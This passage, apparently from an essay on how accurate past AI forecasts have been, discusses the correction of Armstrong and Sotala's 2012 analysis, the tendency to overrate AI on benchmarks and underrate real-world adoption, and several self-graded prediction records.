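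Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. Some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. With the people sorted properly, 54% of researchers who specialized in AGI gave a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI evidently expect it sooner, which fits the selection argument.

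They also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked like the rest. This is less damning than it sounds, because the failed group was bound to contain mostly short forecasts. A prediction from 1965, for example, could fail by 2012 only if its date was less than 47 years away. Someone who keeps predicting AGI in 20 years will also be right eventually. In 2010 that meant predicting AGI for 2030, which many forecasters now consider reasonable.

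Armstrong and Sotala's most lasting point is the distinction between steady work and insight. People can extrapolate the first, as with the speed of computer chips, but they have little basis for predicting the second. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight, and guessed from its age that a proof was probably not imminent. The forecasters of 2026 were wrong about that problem in the way this distinction would suggest.

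### Benchmarks and daily life

Many of these errors fit a pattern in which people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what it will do in the world. A 2016 survey of AI researchers contains both errors. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050, but a DeepSeek model did so on a past paper in 2025. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could by then. Hinton's and Musk's wrong forecasts fit the pattern too, as does the AI Digest forecast about public concern.

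The revenue forecasts are an exception, because sales are an effect on the world and even enthusiasts underestimated them. The AI Digest respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high" in 2025, and it did. On the three risk ratings with a clear outcome, their median forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

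The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on what AI companies would do, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. These grades are self-assigned, and the last two categories had only four predictions each. Several of the misses came true later, including a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year.

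These records suggest that the important difference between the predictions is how many other people have to act before they can come true. Anyone can subscribe to a chatbot in a minute, so revenue can grow as fast as the models improve. Replacing a radiologist requires a hospital, a regulator and an insurer to agree, and a million robotaxis require factories and permits. This explains the revenue figures, which the simple pattern does not, but the evidence is thin. Hinton's and Musk's forecasts are famous because they failed, and the AI Digest survey had only two questions about money and public opinion. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's practical effects, which would give forecasters trends to extrapolate, as they already have for benchmarks.
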